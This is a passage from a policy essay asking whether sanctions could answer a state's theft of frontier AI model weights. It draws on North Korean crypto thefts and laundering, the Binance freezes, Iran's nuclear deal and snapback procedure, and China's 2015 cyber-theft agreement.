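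Users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that IEEPA lets the government block foreigners' property, but that Tornado Cash's unalterable programs are not property because nobody can own or control them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. If a thief published stolen weights, someone running a downloaded copy might similarly argue that no foreign person controls it. The ruling does not protect an identifiable company or broker whose assets the government freezes.

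In October 2025 FinCEN used Section 311 again, cutting off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, from the American financial system. Huione's online marketplace held payments in escrow for money launderers and their customers. American authorities later seized servers the group used, according to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group*.

On October 28, 2026, the Treasury listed ten people and one organisation over schemes in which North Koreans take remote IT jobs under false identities. *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) itemises transactions and earnings that total about $8 million. The next day, hackers stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The listing was unlikely to prevent that theft, because IT workers and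 hackers earn money in different ways. Still, the sums show how small a listed network can be compared with a single large theft.

International monitoring weakened in the meantime. A panel of experts had investigated sanctions evasion for the Security Council, but Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024 and it disbanded the next month. In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and Britain, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. The MSMT uses its members' intelligence as well as public sources. It has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

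North Korean workers abroad earned an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025, nearly all of it in China and Russia, according to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The UN deadline for sending these workers home had passed six years earlier. The MSMT notified 35 countries before it published *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026).

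Some governments have acted on the team's findings. Argentina froze assets in one laundering case, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger (Greig, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, 2026). In October 2026 the European Union, Australia and the United States imposed new sanctions related to North Korea (春夏冬, *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明*, 2026). Such measures do little about launderers in China, who are harder to replace.

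### Counting the thefts

Transfers on most blockchains are public. Analysts at companies such as Chainalysis, TRM Labs and Elliptic identify groups of addresses that seem to have the same owner, then look for links to earlier thefts, such as a reused address or a familiar laundering route. The FBI can add intelligence and evidence from the victims' computers. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the Bybit exchange in February 2025, the FBI publicly attributed the theft to North Korea within days (Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack*, 2025).

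| Year | Chainalysis | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $29 million | |
| 2018 | $522 million | |
| 2019 | $271 million | |
| 2020 | $300 million | |
| 2021 | $429 million | |
| 2022 | $1.65 billion | |
| 2023 | $661 million | |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | MSMT: at least $1.19 billion |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion, to early December | MSMT: at least $1.65 billion, to September |
| 2026 | | TRM Labs: $7.4 billion, to October 30 |

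The MSMT's figures come from *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) and include only thefts that MSMT members could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. By early October 2025, Elliptic had linked more than $2 billion in thefts to North Korea, over $350 million more than the MSMT counted through the end of September. The counts are not fully independent, because Chainalysis contributed to the MSMT's work.

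Companies also revise old totals, as Chainalysis did when it cut its estimate of thefts in 2023 from about $1 billion to $661 million. Its annual figures in the table add up to $7.2 billion, but its cumulative total in December 2025 was $6.75 billion, according to Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* implies a total of $5.4 billion for 2017 to 2025. These totals could also be too low, since analysts can't count thefts that nobody has detected or traced to North Korea.

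All these figures measure what the thieves took, which may be more than they could spend. Analysts generally value coins at their price when they were stolen, but a thief may have to sell them quickly at a discount. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) notes that TRM's totals also exclude phishing, fraud and the income of IT workers.

### Did sanctions fail, or make the thefts worse?

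North Korea stole far more money after the UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 than before, so the sanctions did not stop the thefts. It is much harder to tell whether they reduced them, because there is no similar country without sanctions to compare it with. North Korea's hackers might have stolen even more if they could have banked the money freely.

Sanctions may instead have pushed the government towards theft by closing off legal income. But North Korea was already stealing on a large scale before Resolution 2270. In February 2016, a month before the resolution, hackers whom American prosecutors later tied to North Korea tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and took $81 million. Earlier sanctions were in force then, so this does not rule out the explanation. Iran and Russia are also under heavy sanctions, and neither government has a comparable record of robbing cryptocurrency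 exchanges, but both have oil to sell and so have less need to steal.

The growth of the cryptocurrency market is another partial explanation, since exchanges now hold far more worth stealing. But a bigger market should have enriched other thieves too. TRM attributes 7 percent of the value stolen worldwide in 2020 to North Korea, and 66 percent in the first half of 2026, before the Binance theft. North Korea evidently improved more than other thieves at stealing large sums.

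A few large thefts also dominate the yearly totals. TRM attributes 100 thefts to North Korea since 2017, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen. In the first half of 2026, North Korean hackers took $643 million, down 62 percent from about $1.7 billion a year earlier. The Binance theft in October then made 2026 by far the worst year on record, so crediting sanctions with the first-half fall would have been premature.

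Excluding each year's largest theft, North Korea stole about $1 billion in 2024, $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 (the 2026 figure is based on TRM's count). These totals show no steady trend, and a rise or fall in a single year is almost no evidence of whether a new sanction worked.

### What happened after the Tornado Cash listing

The effect of listing one mixer is easier to study than the effect of sanctions on a whole country, because the blockchain records the mixer's use before and after the listing. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that use of Tornado Cash dropped after it was listed and that its users became less diverse. They also found that some of the operators who assemble Ethereum's blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions, but others continued to accept them, so users could still deposit and withdraw.

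A smaller pool makes a mixer less useful to thieves, since each withdrawal has fewer possible sources. But much of the decline may have come from law-abiding users, who had the most reason to obey the sanctions. The study measured activity on the mixer, not how much stolen money North Korea spent.

Hackers could also switch between services. After the authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023, Elliptic reported that Lazarus had returned to Tornado Cash, which was still under sanctions. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the Binance thieves also used Tornado Cash in 2026, after its removal from the sanctions list, to fund a wallet for the attack. Sanctioning a mixer probably makes laundering slower and more expensive, but the evidence that it reduces theft is weak.

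### The race to freeze Binance's coins

The Binance theft is better evidence that depending on others can hurt a thief. Coins began leaving the exchange at about 4:20 pm Eastern time on October 29. Billions of dollars' worth were stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can disable them at any address. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of Ethereum, have no issuer that could do this.

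The thieves therefore hurried to swap $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, taking a 12 percent loss in nearly 20 minutes. The freezes had begun by 5:14 pm. Issuers and other companies froze close to $3 billion within the first day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). By November 23 the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, a little less than half of what the thieves took. It had also asked a court for forfeiture of $1.1 billion of that, according to the US Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

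These recoveries relied on court orders and the issuers' control over their coins, so they would have been possible without new sanctions. Sanctions are part of the reason companies help, because a company that knowingly handled North Korean money would risk heavy penalties. Sanctions also depend on political will. On the day the FBI blamed North Korea, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea" (Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance*, 2026). Such doubts make punishment seem less likely to a thief.

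TRM reported that at the end of October the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. Two weeks later they were laundering stolen funds through mixers, exchanges and bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another (The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen*, 2026). *When Crypto Theft Becomes State Policy* cites Chainalysis's finding that North Korean laundering typically takes about 45 days, often through Chinese-language services. Unlicensed traders, many of them in China, then exchange the coins for ordinary money. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder the proceeds of thefts and IT work.

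Each of these steps gives investigators a chance to trace, freeze or seize the money, and gives the Treasury someone to sanction. But North Korean officials have also used stablecoins directly in deals involving military equipment and raw materials such as copper. If suppliers accept the coins, North Korea doesn't need a bank to turn them into cash.

### Stolen coins and stolen weights

A state can use a stolen model without selling it or showing it to anyone. If an army runs the model on its own chips to look for weaknesses in foreign software, there is no launderer to sanction and no payment to freeze. The developer cannot disable the stolen copy the way an issuer can disable a stablecoin. Seizing one copy also does not undo the theft, as seizing stolen coins can, because the state may have others.

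North Korea's thefts are therefore a poor guide to what sanctions would do against a state that keeps a stolen model for itself. They are a better guide when the state needs other people's money or help:

| What the state does | Whom it depends on | What financial sanctions can do |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on machines it already has | Nobody outside the state | Almost nothing |
| Buys the weights from a thief | The seller and whoever handles the payment | Freeze the payment or the broker's assets |
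| Buys chips or rents computing | Suppliers, shippers and their banks | Block payments and raise costs |
| Sells copies of the weights | Buyers and payment services | Penalise buyers, though each one can resell the file |
| Sells access to the model | Customers and payment services | Interrupt regular payments and penalise customers |
| Uses the model to steal money | Launderers, exchanges and cash traders | Freeze and recover some of the proceeds |

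Sanctions have a better chance of interrupting sales of access to a stolen model than sales of copies. Customers who rent access keep paying, and each payment is another chance to identify the seller, whereas someone who buys a copy can pay once, in cryptocurrency, and never deal with the seller again. If the rental service were public, the model's developer could also send it test prompts and check the responses for a fingerprint.

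A state could also use a model to make money through crime. According to the US Justice Department, a North Korean campaign called FaceStealer used deepfake videos and fake online meetings to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. There is no public evidence that the hackers used a stolen model. If they had, investigators could have pursued the stolen cryptocurrency with their usual methods, but recovering it would not have deprived the hackers of the model.

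American lawmakers have begun to consider North Korea in connection with AI, so far mainly because of distillation. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* describes a bill that would have a government agency and AI companies develop voluntary standards for detecting distillation. The Treasury has also proposed extending restrictions on American investment in sensitive technology to North Korea, though there is almost no such investment there.

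Reducing North Korea's income would not stop it from running a stolen model. A trillion-weight model needs sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the $2.4 billion that the Binance thieves still held would buy 4,800 such sets. Even if laundering and smugglers' mark-ups took 99 percent of the money, the remaining $24 million would buy 48. North Korea would have more trouble finding a supplier willing to deliver the chips, and financial sanctions add to that difficulty mainly by making banks and traders afraid to take part in the sale.

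## Trade sanctions, sanctions relief and Iran's nuclear programme

Trade sanctions cut a country's ordinary income. A state with oil to sell could still afford sixteen AI chips, but sanctions can make its leaders willing to offer concessions in return for relief. Iran is the best-documented test of that idea. It lost most of its oil sales, accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief, lost the relief, and then expanded the programme far beyond the old limits.

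Iran's programme also began with stolen technology. In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the European company Urenco. His network later sold the designs to Iran, which used them for its first centrifuges. Negotiators could not remove Iran's knowledge of the designs, so they limited its centrifuges and uranium.

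### Embargoes, tankers and tariffs

An embargo bans trade with the target in some or all goods. If only some buyers take part, the target sells to the others at a discount. Suppose a state exports 1 million barrels of oil a day at $70 each, earning about $25.6 billion a year. If its usual customers leave and new ones demand a $10 discount, it loses about $3.7 billion a year. If the new customers also take only 400,000 barrels a day, it loses almost $17 billion. The effect of an embargo therefore depends heavily on how much countries outside it buy and at what price.

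The United States used secondary sanctions to put pressure on countries that bought Iranian oil. Under a law of December 2011, a foreign bank that handled payments for the oil could lose its accounts in the United States unless its country had significantly reduced its purchases in the previous 180 days. China and India could keep buying without risking this penalty as long as they kept reducing their purchases. From February 2013, buyers also had to hold the payments in their own countries, where Iran could spend them mainly on local goods.

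Sanctions can also target shipping insurance. Most ports turn away tankers without insurance against spills and collisions, and a group of insurers based largely in London covers about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage. When the European Union banned insurance for Iranian oil cargoes in July 2012, even buyers permitted to import the oil struggled to find ships, and Japan had to offer state insurance to keep its imports going.

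Iran came to rely on a shadow fleet of tankers with obscure owners and false papers. In November 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned an India-based couple whom it accused of creating fraudulent ship registries, according to Republic World's *United States Announces Fresh Iran-Related Sanctions, Says Treasury Dept*. Since at least 2014, their websites had allegedly offered registration on behalf of countries that had never authorised it. The business therefore appears to have survived for about twelve years before these sanctions, though the need for false papers makes every voyage more expensive.

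A punitive tariff taxes trade without banning it. The importer pays, and the foreign seller loses only if it cuts its price or sells less. Economists who studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 found that American buyers bore nearly all the cost. A tariff on Iranian goods would achieve little, because the United States buys almost nothing from Iran. Tariffs are more useful against a state that sells a lot to the sanctioning countries, or against that state's customers, if the law allows them.

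### Who bears the cost

Ordinary people bear much of the cost of a broad embargo. Dario Laudati and Hashem Pesaran estimated that without sanctions Iran's economy would have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year between 1989 and 2019, instead of about 3 percent. Over thirty years, even one extra percentage point of growth a year would have made the economy about a third larger.

Sanctions laws usually exempt food and medicine, but banks can still refuse to process payments for them. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Iranians with leukaemia, epilepsy and a rare skin disease had trouble getting treatment because foreign banks and suppliers refused even legal business with Iran.

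In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries. They attributed about 564,000 deaths a year worldwide to sanctions that states impose without the UN, and found no clear effect from UN sanctions. They tried to account for the fact that governments often sanction countries already in crisis, but no statistical method can do so completely.

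Such numbers can be unreliable, as they were in Iraq in the 1990s. A 1999 survey suggested that about 500,000 more Iraqi children had died than if earlier trends had continued, and critics of the UN embargo cited it for years. Surveys after the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003 found no comparable rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 data.

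Sanctioned governments can also hide the harm that sanctions cause. In August 2025 the Tehran Chamber of Commerce projected that inflation could reach 90 percent in a pessimistic scenario if UN sanctions returned. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, reported that Revolutionary Guard intelligence officers then questioned members of the chamber, which retracted the projection.

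An oil embargo over a stolen model would probably do the least harm to the people who decide whether to keep it. In Iran, the Revolutionary Guard has a large role in the oil trade, and smuggling benefits those who control ports and borders. Most of the burden would fall on people who had no say in the theft, so governments considering an embargo would need good reason to think it could change the leaders' decision.

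### Twenty years of pressure on Iran

Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and nuclear weapons use about 90 percent. Most of the enrichment work is in the early stages, so a stock at 60 percent needs little more work to reach weapons grade. The oil figures below are estimates, and later revisions have made some of the swings in growth smaller.

| Period | Main measures | Oil exports, barrels a day | Economy | Enrichment |
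|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | UN bans on nuclear and missile trade | About 2.5 million | Grew overall | From 164 centrifuges to over 8,000; 20 percent from 2010 |
| 2011–2013 | US and EU measures on oil and banks | 2.5 million in 2011, about 1.1 million in 2013 | Shrank by about 7 percent in 2012 | About 19,000 centrifuges |
| 2016–2017 | Relief under the nuclear deal | About 2.5 million in 2017 | Grew by about 13 percent in 2016 | No more than 3.67 percent |
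| 2018–2020 | US sanctions restored | About 0.4 million in 2020 | Shrank by about 6 percent in 2018 and 7 percent in 2019 | Up to 4.5 percent from July 2019 |
| 2021 to mid-2025 | US sanctions, with weaker enforcement until 2025 | About 1.5 million in 2024 | Grew in most years | 60 percent from April 2021 |
| Late 2026 | UN and US sanctions, and a US naval blockade | Almost none | No reliable figure | Unknown |

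The first UN sanctions targeted nuclear and missile goods and specific individuals, and barely restricted ordinary trade. The American and European sanctions of 2010 to 2012 were much broader. In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim deal, and in July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

The 2015 deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent and its stockpile at 300 kilograms of an enriched uranium compound (about 203 kilograms of uranium). Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia, took roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and admitted more inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

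President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then exceeded them in steps. By August 2025 it had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, according to a letter from Britain, France and Germany described in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

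In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA. UN sanctions returned that September. A second war began in February 2026, and in April the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that paused the fighting and promised sanctions relief, but it collapsed within weeks, and the blockade resumed on July 14.

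Iran's exports fell to 50,789 barrels a day in September and 15,806 in October, according to United Against Nuclear Iran, an American group that campaigns for pressure on Tehran (Orth, *USA kontrolliert*, 2026). The October total was a single small shipment of liquefied gas. The group counts only cargoes that cross the blockade line, so its figures exclude oil waiting on tankers inside it. The energy consultancy FGE NexantECA also found that exports had fallen to almost nothing, and it saw little chance of an imminent peace deal (Bloomberg, *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says*, 2026).

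A naval blockade caused that collapse. In 2024, when Iran faced American sanctions but no blockade, it still exported about 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, mostly to China. The figures for late 2026 are therefore poor evidence of what trade sanctions can do to an oil exporter.

The United States and Iran were still at an impasse at the start of December. On November 23 the US Treasury had sanctioned 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators, and linked Iranian shadow banking to about $14.7 billion in transactions since January 2025, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had told the Financial Times that indirect talks were continuing, including on the buried uranium (Israel National News' *US imposes new Iran sanctions, Bessent warns*).

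### Did pressure bring Iran to the table?

Supporters of sanctions credit them for the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran's oil exports more than halved between 2011 and 2013, its economy shrank, and in June 2013 voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the sanctions. An interim deal followed five months later.

The dates mostly fit, but the talks started earlier than that account suggests. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012, the month the European oil embargo took full effect, and again in March 2013, when Rouhani's hard-line predecessor was still in office. The recession and the election came too late to explain the first meeting, but economic pressure may still have prompted it, since banks and oil buyers had been pulling back since the American law of December 2011.

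Iran had also offered to limit its nuclear programme before the oil sanctions. In 2005 it proposed to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the European negotiators wanted it to have none. In May 2010 it agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States rejected the arrangement and secured new UN sanctions the next month. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and the Americans had indicated that Iran might keep some enrichment. Both sides had changed their positions, the Americans partly because Iran's programme had grown.

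Critics of sanctions argue that Iran's nuclear programme grew under sanctions and paused only in exchange for relief. Iran went from 164 centrifuges to about 19,000 while sanctions tightened. It stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent when it got relief, and expanded the programme again after Trump withdrew that relief.

Iran has also limited its nuclear programme without any relief from sanctions. It suspended enrichment from late 2003 to 2005, soon after the American invasion of Iraq and under the threat of referral to the Security Council. Sanctions also do not fully explain why Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. Its oil exports were recovering by then, and a new American president was negotiating a return to the nuclear deal. Saboteurs had attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz days earlier, and parliament had ordered enrichment to 20 percent after assassins killed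 a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020. Iran may have been retaliating, or seeking more concessions in the talks.

The most plausible account combines parts of both. Sanctions made relief valuable to Iran, and an American demand that Iran could accept made a deal possible. After 2018, the pressure on oil sales was heavier than in 2013, but no deal followed. The United States was now demanding that Iran end all enrichment and change its missile programme and regional policy.

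The memorandum of June 2026 came after a war and a blockade, yet it still required large American concessions. According to the text a senior official read out, which appears in Axios' *READ* (2026), the United States would immediately let Iran sell oil and would later end all sanctions, while the details of what happened to the uranium were left to 60 days of talks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that the American concessions went beyond those in the 2015 deal. However, Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, so the concessions were made partly to reopen an oil route.

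### Counted uranium and uncounted files

Iran could trade nuclear concessions for sanctions relief because inspectors could measure the concessions. Inspectors weigh uranium, seal its containers and compare the stock with what the centrifuges could have produced. If 100 kilograms go missing, the stock no longer matches the records. Any uranium that Iran ships to Russia reduces its stock by the same amount.

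Copying a file leaves no such gap. The developer's logs may show how the file left its servers, but not how many times the thief has copied it since.

An inspector can prove that a drive no longer holds the file by filling the drive with random numbers and reading them back. If a drive that holds exactly one terabyte returns a terabyte of random numbers, it has no space left for anything else. But the test covers only the drives that the inspector can reach. It would miss a copy on a drive in a safe, and if the owner had encrypted that copy, an inspector who found it might not recognise it.

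Defectors and interviews could expose a hidden copy of a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many claims about AI. These methods are better at finding a violation than at confirming compliance, because if nobody comes forward, the state may have deleted every copy or may have kept one that very few people know about.

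Inspectors can also lose track of uranium. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. In November 2026 it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

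But inspectors who regained access could find and reweigh the uranium, and every kilogram they found would reduce the amount missing. Finding one copy of a stolen model's weights would not reduce the number of other copies, and no one could account for them all from the moment of the theft.

A hidden copy of a model also leaves little warning time. The 2015 deal gave other governments about a year to react if Iran broke it, but a state with suitable machines could be running a hidden copy within hours.

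### What the thief could offer instead

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Inspectors can count them, check their serial numbers against the makers' records, and ship them out of the country or destroy them. Suppose a state has 2,000 H100s, enough to run about 6,250 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. If it gives up all but 96, it can run about 300. The members could measure this large reduction without having to know whether the state had deleted the file. This works less well for smuggled chips, which may not appear in any sales record linking them to the country.

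A state could also open its data centres to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count chips, install cameras and check what the machines are doing. But most of the methods they describe need years of research first, and some of the best would not stop a state from using a stolen model. For example, they suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. This would prevent a large training run across many groups, but each group could still answer text prompts efficiently, which is what a state would want from a stolen model.

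Inspectors would therefore have to check which model each machine was running. They could compare the weights in use with the stolen ones, if the developer and the host both trusted the place where this was done. These checks could keep the stolen model out of large declared data centres, but they would not detect a copy running on sixteen chips in a military basement. Inspection would therefore mainly limit how much the state could use the model.

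Joining the AI agreement would be a bigger concession. The state would accept the training limits, its chips would be monitored, and members would have a clear legal claim if it broke the rules. But other states might conclude that stealing a model earns an invitation and a reward. The draft agreement would also let the new member buy chips, when a shortage of chips had limited its use of the stolen model. Members could avoid this by admitting the state but supplying chips only to data centres under constant inspection.

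The easiest concession for the state to offer is a promise not to pass the model on. Nobody could detect a breach until a copy surfaced elsewhere, and even then the copy might have come from the developer or the original thief. The promise is still worth having because keeping it is often in the state's own interest, since a military gains more from a model that its rivals do not have. A government desperate for money has a stronger motive to sell, so some financial relief could make the promise easier to keep.

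All these offers depend on inspectors' continued access, which military force can end. Iran has told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume while the American military threat lasts, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Since the June 2025 strikes, the agency has carried out only one inspection in Iran, at the Bushehr power station in September 2026. The draft AI agreement permits strikes on a violator's hardware, but members that carried them out might lose the inspections that any sanctions relief depended on.

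### Snapback, step by step

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected Iran to cheat, or at least wanted to be able to respond if it did. The deal got round the veto on new UN sanctions by requiring the Security Council to vote to keep the relief:

1. A party that believes another is in "significant non-performance" refers the dispute to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the party may notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
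3. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
4. The resolution passes only with nine votes and no veto.
5. If it has not passed when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member that was still party to the deal could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by giving notice and vetoing the resolution to continue relief. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. The resolution failed on September 19, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. China and Russia then proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same vote on September 26 (Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025)). The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

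On paper the procedure worked as designed, but governments still disagree about whether it was valid. Russia argued that the Europeans had skipped the dispute procedure. China, Russia and Iran maintain that the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired in October 2025, ending the Security Council's role. The Europeans reply that only the paragraphs suspending sanctions expired (Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). By September 2026 the UN committee responsible for the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). In practice each country decides how strictly to enforce the sanctions. Canada, for example, has reimposed sanctions on 11 Iranian organisations after lifting them in 2016 (The Jerusalem Post's *Canada reimposes sanctions on Iran nuclear entities*).

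An AI agreement could include a similar snapback clause. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block sanctions. With a snapback clause, sanctions relief for a state that had stolen a model would end unless both voted to continue it. China might refuse such a clause after seeing the Europeans restore sanctions on Iran over Chinese objections. But it might accept, because the clause would also let China end relief for an American partner. Neither government is likely to accept the clause for sanctions on itself.

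The Iranian case suggests how to draft a snapback clause for an AI agreement. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the nuclear deal, and most Security Council members replied that it was no longer a party. An AI agreement should therefore state who may trigger snapback and whether they keep that right if they leave. It should define violations by facts that inspectors can record, such as a locked door or missing chips. The clause should also have no fixed end date, because the Europeans had to trigger snapback against Iran before their right to do so expired.

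Snapback is too slow to stop a state from using a hidden model. Its two stages can last 65 days, and the state could run the model throughout. The procedure also restores restrictions without recovering unfrozen money the state has spent or chips already in its data centres. Members could keep more control by renting the state computing power in their own countries, which they could switch off the same day. Inspectors would have to make sure the state was not running the stolen model on it.

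### Relief that a later government can withdraw

Snapback protects the side that grants relief, but the state that receives it has no equivalent protection if the other side breaks the deal first. Iran had already filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete when Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. European governments still supported the deal and set up a payment channel for trade with Iran. But European companies feared losing access to the American market, so the channel handled almost no trade before it closed in 2023.

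Suppose sanctions relief is worth $10 billion a year to a state and has a 90 percent chance of continuing each year. Ignoring interest, its expected value is 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), or $90 billion. If the chance is 50 percent, the same offer is worth $10 billion. A state that doubts the other side's next government will keep the relief in place will demand much more of it for the same concession, or insist on payment first.

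The memorandum of June 2026 shows both effects. Under its terms, negotiations on a final deal would start only after the United States began to lift the blockade, permit oil sales and release frozen funds. But American officials said the release of funds depended on Iran's behaviour, according to *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War*. Trump had also said publicly that he would go back to bombing if he did not like the memorandum.

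On June 21, the Treasury issued a licence permitting Iranian oil sales until August 21. It revoked the licence on July 7, after Iran struck ships in the strait and the United States responded with air strikes. Companies had ten days to end their deals, and any payment to a sanctioned party had to go into a blocked account. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) explains that the Treasury can revoke such a licence at any time without notice, and that ending all the sanctions requires Congress.

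The licence was hard to use even while it was valid. It did not cover dealings with the Revolutionary Guard, and the Treasury had designated Iran's national oil company as an agent or affiliate of the Guard. The State Department had not publicly waived separate penalties for foreign buyers, and British and European sanctions still applied. Cautious oil traders could reasonably have decided to wait, and Iran would then have received little for the concession it was supposed to make.

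A government can make relief more credible, but only partly. Just Security suggests coordinating with allies, waiving sanctions that Congress wrote into law, promising not to prosecute companies that deal with the Guard, and giving them more time to leave if the policy changes. The June memorandum also provided for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse a final deal. The Council unanimously endorsed the 2015 deal, but the United States still left it. Cash and delivered goods are the only relief that a later president cannot take back, but they also give the state the least reason to comply afterwards.

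A state with a stolen model could keep a hidden copy in case sanctions relief was withdrawn, which Iran could not do with the uranium it shipped to Russia. This would make a deal less risky for the state and easier to sign, but the members would get less from it. They could reasonably grant relief for as long as chips stayed removed and data centres stayed open to inspection, but should grant very little for a promise to delete the file.

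## Sanctions on a state that can retaliate, with China as the case

China is probably the state best able to exploit a stolen frontier model, because its companies already train near-frontier models and Huawei makes chips that could run one. It would also be the most expensive state to sanction. The United States and China traded about $582 billion in goods in 2024, and China refines nearly all of some minerals that factories around the world use. China can hurt other economies by refusing export licences, whereas Iran did so mainly by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

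There is no known Chinese theft of frontier weights, so the evidence on how China would respond to sanctions comes from earlier disputes over trade secrets, chips and distillation.

### The agreement of September 2015

The best argument for threatening China with sanctions is what happened in 2015. That April, President Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of companies that profit from stolen trade secrets. In late August, The Washington Post reported that his administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies and individuals. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington a few weeks later, and he first sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior security official, for several days of talks. On September 25, the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to help its own companies, and Obama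 never imposed the sanctions.

Xi's visit set a deadline for the threatened sanctions, and the demand was narrow enough for China to accept because both governments could continue to spy for national security. Washington could easily make the same promise, since it maintained that it already did not steal for American companies.

FireEye, an American security company, then looked for a change in behaviour. Its June 2016 report, *Redline Drawn*, examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them against American organisations. About 60 were under way in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

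But FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies. Xi was also fighting corruption in the army, which made it riskier for soldiers to hack companies for private profit. At the end of 2015, he moved many of the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. FireEye thought the remaining hackers had become more selective, so they may also have been harder to detect. The threat of sanctions may have helped keep the number of intrusions low, but it cannot have started the decline.

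China's restraint did not last. In 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese commercial cyber theft was continuing. In November of that year Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. By then the Trump administration had imposed tariffs on China, partly in response to such theft, so China already faced some of the penalties it might have hoped to avoid by keeping its promise.

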